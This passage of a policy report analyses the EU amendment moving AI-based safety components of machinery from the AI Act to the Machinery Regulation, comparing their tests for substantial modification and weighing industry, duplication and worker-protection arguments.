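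The two tests would apply differently to an owner who retrains a detector. Suppose the owner of the robot cell retrains the camera's model on pictures from the factory, without involving the supplier, and the model becomes less accurate at detecting crouching people. Under the AI Act's test, this change would be substantial if it affected compliance with the accuracy requirement. Under the Machinery Regulation, it would be substantial only if the higher risk also required extra protection of the specified kind.

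The AI Act's test does not carry over to machinery. The Act's articles on new assessments and on who becomes a provider no longer apply, and the Commission does not have to reflect them. The Commission's new power covers only the requirements in Annex III, so the Commission cannot use it to change the definition in Article 3(16). Part of the test may return indirectly through the AI Act's article on quality management, which requires procedures for managing modifications. That would oblige manufacturers to control their own changes, but it would not make an owner who retrains a model a manufacturer.

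### The dispute over moving machinery

The industry argues for the move on the grounds that one machine should not have to satisfy two laws about the same risk. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, describes the earlier arrangement as a dual regulatory framework that the amendment streamlines. Each law would have required a supplier of a person detector to assess risks, write technical documentation and show that the product was secure. The standards meant to make this easier under the AI Act were late. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the recitals of the Machinery Regulation, and a small company can rarely afford separate specialists for each law.

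The evidence for duplication is mixed. The European Union acknowledges in the amendment's recitals that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". In another recital, it describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them" and notes that companies could already combine their risk and quality management under both. The notified bodies for machinery had agreed that they could check the AI Act's requirements without becoming full notified bodies under that Act. A supplier could therefore have dealt with a single body, although that body would still have had to apply two sets of rules.

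Trade unions can object that the move removes protections for workers that a law on machine design cannot replace. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. The Commission does not have to reflect this article in the new machinery requirements, and Annex III is a poor place for a duty on employers because it governs how manufacturers design machines. Workers in the robot cell could lose a specific right to know that a trained model now decides when the arm stops. They would still have some protection, because the EU's framework directive on workplace safety already requires employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology.

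Workers also depend on the Commission to deliver the replacement rules on time. The amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and the European Parliament or the Council can reject rules they consider too weak. But if the rules are late or rejected, the AI Act's duties do not automatically apply to machinery again. The Commission's record on the guide and the delays to the AI standards make this a reasonable concern.
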